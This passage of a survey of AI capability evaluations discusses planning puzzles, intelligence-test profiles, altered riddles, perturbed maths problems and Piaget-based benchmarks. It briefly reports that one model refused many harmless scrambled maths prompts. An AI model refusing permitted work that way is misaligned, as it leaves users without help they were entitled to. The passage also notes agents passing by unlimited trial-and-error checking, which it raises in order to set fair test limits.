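Working step by step doesn't always help either. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of a model take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, the pair began to struggle with only four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Huang and colleagues gave models files to track their search. Eight models could use the files properly, but seven of those were no more accurate than with ordinary written reasoning.

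Tools can also change which ability the test measures. If an agent can run code, it can solve Hanoi with a few lines of Python, and Blocksworld with a planning program. This is a sensible approach, but the test then measures programming more than planning. Shojaee and colleagues left out tools for this reason. A tester who wants to know what a model can do in practice should allow tools and choose problems that remain hard with them.

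*Codoku* (2026) is a test of this kind that uses puzzles built from generated programs. An agent can run candidate answers, call a program that checks them, and write its own search. With these tools, five leading models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, but none solved more than 54% of the large ones.

An agent that can call the checker without limit can also succeed by trial and error, so the tester should fix the number of checks and actions and the amount of computing power, and report these limits with the score. Unlimited checking can still be realistic, as when a programmer runs the same tests until they pass. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) combined o1 with an outside checker, which improved its results and guaranteed that any plan the combined system returned was correct.

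Generated puzzles have exact rules and a goal that a program can check, but many practical tasks have neither. The number of steps in these practical tasks is hard to define, so some researchers order them by how long they take a human expert.

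## Why do models pass hard stages and fail easier ones?

Ordering tasks by how long they take a person assumes that quick tasks are easy for a model, but many aren't. Giving models an intelligence test is a good way to see this, because psychologists already know how people's scores on its parts relate to each other.

### An intelligence test for adults

In a Google-led study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six older models. They turned the questions into text or images, left out tasks that require drawing or moving blocks, and had clinical psychologists mark the answers. The average person scores 100 on this scale, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

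| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The models' verbal and working-memory scores were above the 98th human percentile, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbal score (82nd). In perceptual reasoning, five of the six models scored below the 1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th. These tasks include choosing the picture that completes a pattern and spotting what is missing from a drawing.

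GPT-4 Turbo was far better than most people at two of the three things tested and far worse at the third. Someone who saw only its average score of 112 would think it was slightly better than most people at everything.

The memory scores may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Someone who hears a string of digits has to remember it, while a model still has the whole string in its input when it answers. The same doubt applies to children's tests given to models.

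### Six generations of one model family

Most of these scores are so close to the top or bottom of the scale that they can't show progress. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 new items in nine subtests, and gave it to six Gemini models. The digit sequences in the Wechsler test have at most nine digits, while those in the AIQ Benchmark have up to 1,600. These are the results of three of the models on six of the subtests:

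| Subtest | Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word's definition | 184 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Recognise a sequence in reverse | 18 | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Balance scales described in words | 39 | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balance scales shown in pictures | 39 | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Complete a visual pattern | 45 | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53% | 63% | 80% |

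Every ability improved, but at different speeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on sequences far too long for any person to remember, yet it got one in five of the missing-part pictures wrong. Some of the missing parts are subtle, so people may find some of these pictures hard too, but nobody has published human scores on them.

The vocabulary subtest shows how a difficulty order that works for people can fail for models. Its designers chose mostly rare words to make it harder, but the models did about equally well on common and rare words. A word that many people don't know, such as "investiture", probably still appears many times in a training set of trillions of words. Nearly all the answers were also right, which left little room for a difference. A tester would learn nothing about these models by placing a stage of rare words above a stage of common ones.

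### Errors on easy questions

Several of the researchers who later built ADeLe had studied this problem in earlier models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They rated each item's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it, which they estimated from a survey.

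Models made more mistakes on items that people expected to be hard, but even the best models were fully reliable in almost no range of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

When earlier models failed, they often gave no usable answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong one. Recording only right and wrong answers would hide this change, so missing answers and refusals are worth counting separately.

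Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers had added more difficult material to the training data, at the expense of simple examples. They didn't test this explanation, and their study left out models that reason at length or use tools.

Newer models avoid many of the earlier failures on simple text. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 72 AIQ memory items right and missed only one of the 184 vocabulary items. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a survey of comparisons between people and AI, cites GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but need several steps. In 2023, people scored 92% on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but the gap has been shrinking since.

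Some tasks that are easy for people were still very hard for leading models in July 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 85 items that require looking back and forth across an image, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of the six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it led most rankings for reasoning and programming. More reasoning effort barely improved the models' scores.

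An image generator had turned exact diagrams into realistic pictures, which could have changed the correct answers. This probably happened rarely, because humans scored highly. But a count that is off by one gets no credit, so the models may have partial ability that the scores don't measure. When Zhang and colleagues let models write and run their own image-processing programs, accuracy rose to between 25% and 51%. The models often failed to detect when a program had extracted the wrong information from the picture.

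### Four possible causes

A tester who sees a model fail an easy stage can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Form of input | The same items in words and in pictures |
| Targeted training | Checkpoints from before and after that training |
| Little similar material in the training data | The same reasoning in a common setting and a rare one |
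| Contamination | Published items and new ones of the same kind |

The AIQ Benchmark directly compares text and image input. In its two algebra subtests, the model has to work out which shapes will balance a scale, given up to three other balanced scales. Both use the same mathematics, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% with words and 69% with pictures, a difference of eight items out of 39. It could evidently do most of the algebra, so much of its trouble with the pictures must have come from reading them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also found that the gap shrank to three points with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% in both forms. These results weaken their argument that such gaps come from the models' architecture and that more data and computing power may not be enough to close them.

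Targeted training is a plausible cause because some tasks are much easier to train on than others. If a program can mark the answers, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming but not for deciding whether a joke will hurt someone's feelings. The record so far fits this explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that AI has overtaken experts fastest on limited, well-specified tasks that are easy to evaluate. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, likewise argue that progress is concentrated where training data and measures of success are plentiful.

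This is weaker evidence than the algebra comparison, because nobody varied the training. Researchers are also more likely to notice progress on tasks that are easy to measure. One of Mineault and colleagues' examples shows that a convenient check isn't enough. They asked three leading models to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote working boards with draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. A standard chess program would have caught these errors, but the models didn't use one.

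### Does training carry over to other levels?

If training on hard problems also taught models to solve easier ones, targeted training would rarely put the stages out of order. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of each item in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 language models. They split each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, then trained copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one group at a time and tested each copy on the other nine.

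The models mostly improved on items close in difficulty to those they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy items, but the benefit faded quickly towards the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest items did worse on easy ones than before training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Qwen models also improved at other difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

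The smallest benchmark had only 756 items, or about 76 per group, so a single answer could move a group's score by more than a percentage point. Kordi and colleagues also trained the models on written answers, not by rewarding successful attempts, and earlier studies they cite disagree about whether easy or hard examples are better for training. Their results are a good reason to rerun the early stages after training on hard problems, which takes few resources, but they don't prove that such training has made leading models worse at easy ones.

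The study also compared difficulty for models with measures of human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, but in MMLU-Pro, items with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models (−0.28).

This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that human expectations predicted models' errors well. The results probably differ because Zhou and colleagues' items covered a much wider range, from adding single digits to adding 100-digit numbers, while Kordi and colleagues compared items within one benchmark. People may be able to tell which stage is harder for a model when the stages are far apart, but not which of two school science questions is harder.

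### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed 30 riddles in this way. Nine models answered all the originals and all the altered versions ten times each, and 100 people answered six items each:

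| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The altered riddles were easier for people but harder for all the models. About 91% of the models' errors on them came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. Questions worded like riddles nearly always have a trick, so a model trained on many of them could learn to answer that way. This is evidence that how often a pattern appears in the training data affects performance, even when the question is new.

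Fascendini and colleagues tested separately for contamination by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which they could hardly have done without having seen them before. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the original riddles, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models.

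The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Contamination can therefore raise a score, but it can also lower one if a new item closely resembles a famous one. It's hard to separate the effect of contamination from that of frequency here, because the riddles that models have memorised are probably also the ones that people imitate and discuss most.

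None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice that the riddles had been altered. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the altered riddles literally. Some of them are also odd questions, such as "What has keys and can open locks?"

### Changing a problem but keeping its logic

The altered riddles keep most of the wording but change the reasoning. Other tests do the reverse, which is a better way to find out whether a model can repeat a calculation in a new setting. These invented items show the difference:

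| Version | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 5 eggs. How many unbroken eggs does she have? | 19 |
| Same logic, new details | Omar buys 3 boxes of 9 pens and loses 7 pens. How many pens does he have? | 20 |
| Same logic, larger numbers | Ann buys 38 boxes of 46 eggs and breaks 157 eggs. How many unbroken eggs does she have? | 1,591 |
| Similar wording, different logic | Ann buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and paints 5 eggs. How many unbroken eggs does she have? | 24 |

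An altered version of a known puzzle needs a different answer, or a model that has memorised the original answer would still get it right. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changes the details of 25 classic puzzles so that the same kind of reasoning leads to a new answer.

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known test of this kind. It turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names, numbers and other details can be changed (*LPDS*, 2026), and generates 50 versions of each problem. GSM-Symbolic reported that accuracy fell across 25 models and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

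Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models, all open-weight. They used a statistical model that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which gives 2.1 for Ann's first purchase and 5.4 for her larger one. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models, so those models may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than logic. With only 100 original problems, the analysis could have missed small drops in the other models, but it still doesn't support the original study's sweeping conclusion.

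Stronger models now handle many such changes. Earlier studies had reported drops of over 30% from reordering a problem's sentences and up to 65% from adding one clause. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from *GSM-Symbolic*'s 100 problems and applies seven kinds of change at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small older model, collapsed when the problem contained irrelevant information, and stronger models were largely unaffected by changes in format and wording.

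*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing two problems together, and gave each model instructions for undoing the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly handled the scrambled problems, while open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower, but this was because it refused many of the scrambled prompts.

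Unscrambling text is a separate task, so these drops don't necessarily reflect weak mathematics. The researchers also counted answers that ran past the output limit as failures, and unscrambling uses some of that limit. In a separate test without scrambling, they gave models several ordinary problems in a row and graded only the last. The open models still did worse on that problem than when they got it alone, which suggests that their own earlier reasoning distracted them.

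*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples in which changes to olympiad-style problems lowered the accuracy of even frontier models. These examples show that weak spots exist, but measuring how common they are requires a random set of altered problems, with numbers from the same range as in the originals.

### Reporting a capability profile

If a model's abilities are this uneven, a single stage number will mislead. The alternative is a capability profile, such as ADeLe's 18 separate scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose another from Google DeepMind, based on how a system compares with people. It covers ten areas, which they call cognitive faculties:

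| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing impulses and switching between approaches |
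| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to other people |

The last two combine several of the others. Under the proposal, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, kept private to prevent contamination and checked by an independent party. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

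Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any cognitive faculty would probably struggle with some real work, however well it did on the rest. But their paper describes a method without reporting results, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Percentiles also stop being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample, as happened with working memory on the Wechsler test.

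Mineault and colleagues studied which abilities developers test. They collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and sorted them using an existing three-level scheme. The first level contains abilities that AI has supposedly mastered, such as understanding language. The second contains abilities on which AI has made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The third contains abilities that researchers have rarely explored, such as social reasoning and lifelong learning.

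Almost all the benchmarks tested second-level abilities but not third-level ones. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a model to discover unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which requires it to work with a customer. None tested first-level abilities on their own, presumably because developers assume current models have them.

That assumption is risky. The scheme puts visual perception on the first level, but Zhang and colleagues found that leading models still fail at visual tasks that people find easy. The audit has other weaknesses. GPT-5.2 assigned the levels, although Mineault and colleagues repeated the process 50 times to check whether the labels were stable. Launch documents may also leave out tests that a developer ran privately. Still, a developer who tests only difficult planning and reasoning will miss failures at easier stages.

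### The case for one overall score

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as they do across the subjects of MMLU, which is an argument for using a single score. The correlation can be high even for open-ended tasks. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) counted how many different, sensible ideas models could produce in answer to a question. Across 30 versions of 19 models, scores on general questions correlated with scores on scientific questions at 0.76.

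A correlation of 0.76 means that one score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Either score is therefore useful for a rough ranking, but the order of the models still differed between the two tests. OpenAI's models did relatively better on general questions and Anthropic's on scientific ones. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, listing many ideas for some and very few for others.

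Scores on two tests can be highly correlated across models even when every model does better on one of them. Across the six Gemini models, scores for recognising reversed sequences and for completing visual patterns have a correlation of about 0.98, yet every model scored 10 to 27 percentage points higher on the sequences. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on the other, but the gap is visible only when the two scores are reported separately.

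An overall score also depends on how many items the test has for each ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 66% of all the AIQ items right, but only 44% of those outside the vocabulary subtest, which makes up 43% of the benchmark. Equal totals can also hide opposite strengths, as they did for people and models on the riddles.

Profiles require more test items, because each ability needs enough of its own. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 80% on each of ten abilities, and a tester uses 20 items for each. By chance alone, its best and worst scores will typically differ by about 25 points. With 200 items per ability, the difference shrinks to less than 10 points.

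One overall score is therefore enough to rank models roughly or track general progress, but a company that wants to know whether a model can read wiring diagrams needs the separate scores. A staged evaluation can provide both if each ability has its own series of stages. A stop rule then ends only the series in which the model failed, so a model that fails on pictures can still be tested on how well it reasons in words.

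## Can the stages of child development be used as a template?

A designer who gives each ability its own series of stages still has to decide which abilities to include and which to test first. Child psychology seems to offer a ready-made answer. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages:

| Stage | Approximate age | A typical achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 0 to 2 | Knowing that a ball still exists when a cloth covers it |
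| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Using words and pictures to stand for things |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 12 | Knowing that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes |
| Formal operational | From 12 | Working out what would follow if an assumption were true |

In one of Piaget's tasks, an adult shows a child two rows with the same number of objects, one more spread out than the other. Young children think the longer row has more objects. According to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, children understand at age six or seven that the numbers are equal. Psychologists call this understanding conservation of number.

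### What Piaget claimed about the order

Piaget accepted that children in different places might reach a stage at very different ages, but he held that the order was the same everywhere and that no child could skip a stage, because each was a prerequisite for the next. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, adds that Piaget considered the stages natural divisions, not just a convenient way to divide a continuous process. Even so, Piaget's own works mostly have three or four stages, and a few have five or six.

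The theory also doesn't easily account for children who grasp the same idea at different ages for different properties. If an adult rolls a ball of clay into a sausage, the amount of clay, its weight and its volume all stay the same. The same logic applies to each, but children typically understand this for amount first, then weight, then volume. Piaget called this horizontal *décalage* (French for a time lag) and attributed it to the "resistance" of the objects. Winstanley points out that this doesn't explain how objects resist. A child who understands amount but not volume is also hard to assign to a single stage.

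Experience can change the order too. Winstanley describes research by Pierre Dasen, who compared Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children with Ebrié children from Ivory Coast. The Inuit and Aboriginal children, whose communities lived by hunting and gathering, learned spatial concepts faster. The Ebrié children, from a farming community that stored and traded food, generally learned conservation faster. A test that put all spatial items before all conservation items could therefore suit one group and not the other. The mix of training data could have a similar effect on language models.

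Where the order does hold, it may result from how the tasks are built. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, calls an order a measurement sequence if the later task consists of the earlier one plus something extra. In Piaget's account of number, for example, a child first learns to match two rows item by item, and later also understands that the rows still match after someone spreads one out. Nobody could do the second without the first, so this order reveals little about how children's minds develop.

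Brainerd also argues that the stages describe behaviour without explaining it. If the only evidence that a child is in stage two is that she fails stage-three tasks, then "she failed because she is in stage two" is circular. Explaining a model's failures by its stage would be circular in the same way. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein also treat stages as descriptions, which are useful because they point to things researchers can observe.

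Winstanley defends a looser version of the theory with fuzzy stages, which have no sharp boundaries. This allows for children who develop unevenly, but a tester would then have to report how well a child fits each stage, which is close to reporting a capability profile.

### CogLM: Piaget's stages as a multiple-choice test

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, turned Piaget's theory into a test for language models. They left out two of the theory's twelve abilities, which require a body, and had experts write 1,220 multiple-choice questions on the other ten. This table gives the scores after correction for guessing:

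| Stage | Ability | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects persist out of sight | 50 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | Basic properties of things | 100 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| 2 | Symbols | 100 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| 2 | Empathy | 100 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| 3 | Reversing an operation | 100 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 92.0 |
| 3 | Conservation | 110 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
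| 3 | Finding a general rule | 100 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 91.6 |
| 4 | Deduction from given rules | 250 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| 4 | Relations between statements | 100 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| 4 | Planning | 210 | 6.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |

These scores are now history. Newer models plan far better, as their results on sliding puzzles show.

GPT-4's average scores fall at each stage, from 97 to 93, 83 and 73. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in people, but the adults averaged 99, 90, 94 and 93. They scored lowest at stage two, mainly because of their low empathy score. Wang and colleagues attribute that score to human selfishness, but the questions may have debatable answers. One asks what present to give a cousin who likes outdoor sports, and the correct answer is a camping tent.

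To check the test against human development, the researchers gave people aged 6 to 20 a questionnaire with ten questions on each ability. Of the 207 completed questionnaires, they discarded those finished in under ten minutes and kept 141. The correlation between score and age was 0.74, so age accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores. Nobody younger than six took part, so these results can't show whether children acquire the stage-one abilities before the others.

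### From stage scores to an age

Wang and colleagues then used regression to predict a person's age from the four stage averages. They fitted the formula to 80% of the questionnaires, and the weights came out in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. The ages they published for the models closely match this formula, with scores in percent:

age = 3.66 + 0.0256 × (stage 1 + 2.6 × stage 2 + 1.4 × stage 3 + 2.5 × stage 4)

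For GPT-4, this gives 20.0 years. The adults came out at 21.5, GPT-3.5 at 16.1 and OPT 6.7B, a small older model, at 6.5.

On the remaining questionnaires, from about 28 people, predicted and real ages had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the formula put those people in nearly the right order. Rank correlation doesn't measure how many years off the predictions were.

The bigger problem is that very different results can produce the same age. A loss of 10 points at stage four lowers the weighted sum by 25. A gain of about 9.6 points at stage two raises it by the same amount (25 / 2.6 ≈ 9.6). These three invented test takers all get an age of 17.6:

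| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test taker A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Test taker B | 90 | 89.6 | 70 | 50 |
| Test taker C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 |

Test taker C has hardly any of the abilities Piaget expected from age 12 onward. C's age would be 16.5 even with a score of zero at stage four.

This is how GPT-4 could be rated "20 years old" even though its planning score was 36 points below the adults'. Planning makes up a third of the stage-four average, so the gap lowers that average by 12 points and GPT-4's rated age by only about nine months.

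The scale also gives odd results at its ends. A program that guesses every answer gets an average corrected score of zero, which corresponds to an age of 3.7 years, while a perfect score corresponds to 22.9 years. Both ages fall outside the range of the people who took the test, which was 6 to 20.

The answer format also affects the estimated age. Wang and colleagues scored base models by the probability of each answer's text, which put the smallest OPT model at 4.8 years. They also tried having it choose an option letter, and with those scores the formula gives about 2.2 years for the same questions.

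### The trouble with age-equivalent scores

An age-equivalent score is the age at which the typical person gets a given test score. Schools use such scores when they report that a child has a reading age of nine. They are easy to misread, even when the person tested is a child.

The amount a child progresses in a year depends on the child's age. Suppose the typical child knows 20 words on a vocabulary test at age 6, 32 at age 8, 47 at age 12 and 50 at age 14. Three extra words equal six months of progress at age 6 but two years at age 12, so a few mistakes can make a teenager seem years behind. CogLM's formula avoids such jumps by converting each point at a given stage into the same number of months, whatever the test taker's score, but it assumes that people develop at a steady rate.

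An age-equivalent score also doesn't show whether a result is unusual. Around half of ten-year-olds read less well than the typical ten-year-old, so a reading age of nine may be ordinary at ten. The score doesn't show what a child can do either. A seven-year-old with a mathematics age of ten may have got every easy sum right but know nothing about fractions.

Another weakness of CogLM's ages is that they depend on the ages of the people sampled. Each one estimates the average age of people in the sample with similar scores, so the same score would probably have produced a higher age if more 20-year-olds had taken the test.

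Age-equivalent scores are easier for parents to understand than scores on an unfamiliar scale, and they can reveal progress that a comparison with other children hides. A child with a severe delay may stay in the lowest 1% for years while their language age rises from two to four, which makes a great difference to daily life.

A human-equivalent age gives a quick impression of progress between generations of models. But the average corrected scores of OPT 6.7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (15.5, 64.0 and 84.7) show the same progress without suggesting that GPT-4 could do whatever a 20-year-old can. Like a stage number, an age should appear with the score for each stage.

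### Do early abilities support later ones in models?

If models developed the way Piaget thought children do, a model that lacked an early ability would struggle with later ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-3.5 that it lacked a particular ability. Its scores on other abilities and on school mathematics fell, and they concluded that advanced abilities depend on early ones. But the prompt telling the model it lacked object permanence began by asking it to imagine being a child under two. A model that plays a toddler well should get mathematics wrong even if its mathematical ability doesn't depend on object permanence.

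Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, looked for such dependencies across many models. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos. In one video, for example, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to locate the ball. The questions cover twelve abilities:

| Stage | Abilities |
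|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Object boundaries, continuity, permanence, spatial properties, perceptual constancy |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics, perspective-taking, conservation, hierarchy |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning, tool use |

One study tested 230 models with 11 prompts each. The models did better on the formal operational abilities than on most of the earlier ones, while people did well throughout. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on the later abilities. For seven of the nine earlier abilities, the benefit of size was significantly smaller, and perspective-taking got worse as models grew.

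Scores on permanence, continuity and spatial properties correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later abilities. This suggests that models can improve at one without the other, which is evidence against the early abilities being strict prerequisites. Yet scores on most of the twelve abilities, including these three, predicted performance on 26 other public benchmarks. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that early abilities are essential for advanced ones, but better training could raise both sets of scores without either depending on the other.

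The finding that models are worse at "early" abilities also depends on what counts as early. Li and colleagues put understanding intentions in the last stage, but they cite an experiment in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort spent on it. Designers who draw on Piaget's theory also order abilities differently. CogLM puts considering other people's perspectives and feelings in stage two, while CoreCognition puts seeing what others see in stage three.

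In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the models' correct answers reflected real understanding. They took 45 questions and changed each image so that the same question had the opposite answer. People did equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Some had apparently relied on familiar patterns, much like the models that failed the altered riddles. Larger models weren't consistently better at avoiding this.

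Models may fail some questions because they don't use knowledge they have. A prompt that described the concept behind the question raised accuracy by over 6%, more than any other prompt.

### Training a model on a school curriculum

Comparisons of finished models can't show whether learning one skill helps with another. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) came closer by controlling what a model learned and when. They built five stages from an American framework for early childhood and the Cambridge primary curriculum. Stage 0 covers children up to age five, and each later stage adds a year, up to age nine.

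Each stage divides broad skills, such as mathematics, into sub-skills, then goals, then indicators, which are specific behaviours a teacher could observe. There are 1,343 indicators in all. A skill graph links an indicator to those that require it, and each link has a strength from 1 to 5. For instance, counting to ten might have a strong link to adding small numbers.

The language model Gemma 3 predicted these links from descriptions of the indicators. Most links run from earlier stages to later ones, but a few run backwards, including one from an English skill in stage 2 to a science skill in stage 1. The graph is therefore a large set of plausible guesses and does not establish what children or models need.

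Gemma also generated 23.4 billion tokens of training text, mostly short stories, conversations and questions with answers. Kalyan and colleagues matched the text to each stage by giving the model an indicator and a word that children of that age typically know. Readability formulas rated the texts for stages 1 and 2 as about equally hard, and those for stage 4 as the hardest.

They then trained small models with 135 million weights from scratch. Some saw a single stage, some saw several stages mixed together, and some saw the stages in order. Gemma graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the scores for questions that apply a skill to a short text:

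| Training data | Stage 0 test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 only | 3.89 | 2.85 | 2.52 | 2.33 | 1.95 |
| Stage 4 only | 3.29 | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.89 |
| All stages, mixed | 3.97 | 3.49 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 2.88 |
| All stages, in order | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 3.17 | 3.05 |

The model that learned the stages in order did best on stage 4 but forgot some of stage 0. Kalyan and colleagues conclude that a progressive order helps models generalise. However, the last part of this model's training was entirely on stage 4, so its advantage there could come from recent training. Training another model on stages 0 to 3 in random order, and then on stage 4, would help separate the two explanations.

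The model trained only on stage 4 is better evidence about prerequisites. It skipped four stages and used less than a third of the training text, yet it matched the mixed model on the stage-4 test (2.89 compared with 2.88). It also did better on stage 0 than on stage 4. So the stages seem to be in a sensible order of difficulty, but this model didn't need separate training on the early ones. Stage-4 texts probably exercise many basic skills too.

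Forgetting was worst for physical development in stage 0 and digital literacy in stage 1, the skills with the fewest links to later indicators. This fits the idea that learning advanced skills also exercises their prerequisites. But the school curriculum used for later stages may rarely mention physical development, and models tend to forget what disappears from their training data.

All the differences between the mixed and ordered models are small, and Kalyan and colleagues used only one set of random starting values. One model, Gemma, wrote the lessons, helped choose the test questions and graded the answers, so any quirks it has could affect every step.

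### Levels of AI as ages of childhood

Tests that involve acting in a home give very different results from CogLM. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes five levels of general AI, to be tested in a simulated world with objects and people. *General Testing*, a web page from BIGAI, the Beijing institute that runs the test, links levels of AI to stages of childhood, such as ages 3–4 and 5–6. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values.

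*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure a "cognitive age". Its eight tasks were designed for the level of five- and six-year-olds and included packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving a puzzle. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, controlled a simulated body through added software for seeing and moving. The models came close to the baseline of 30 points out of 100 on simpler tasks, such as understanding what a button does, but struggled with puzzles and cleaning a room. They did better at choosing gifts, which depends more on language.

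CogLM put GPT-4 at age 20, while GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, struggled with Tong Test tasks for five-year-olds. Both results can be correct, because CogLM uses written questions and the Tong Test requires movement. The added software may also have caused some of the failures. In either case, a model's "age" depends mostly on which abilities the designer chose to test.

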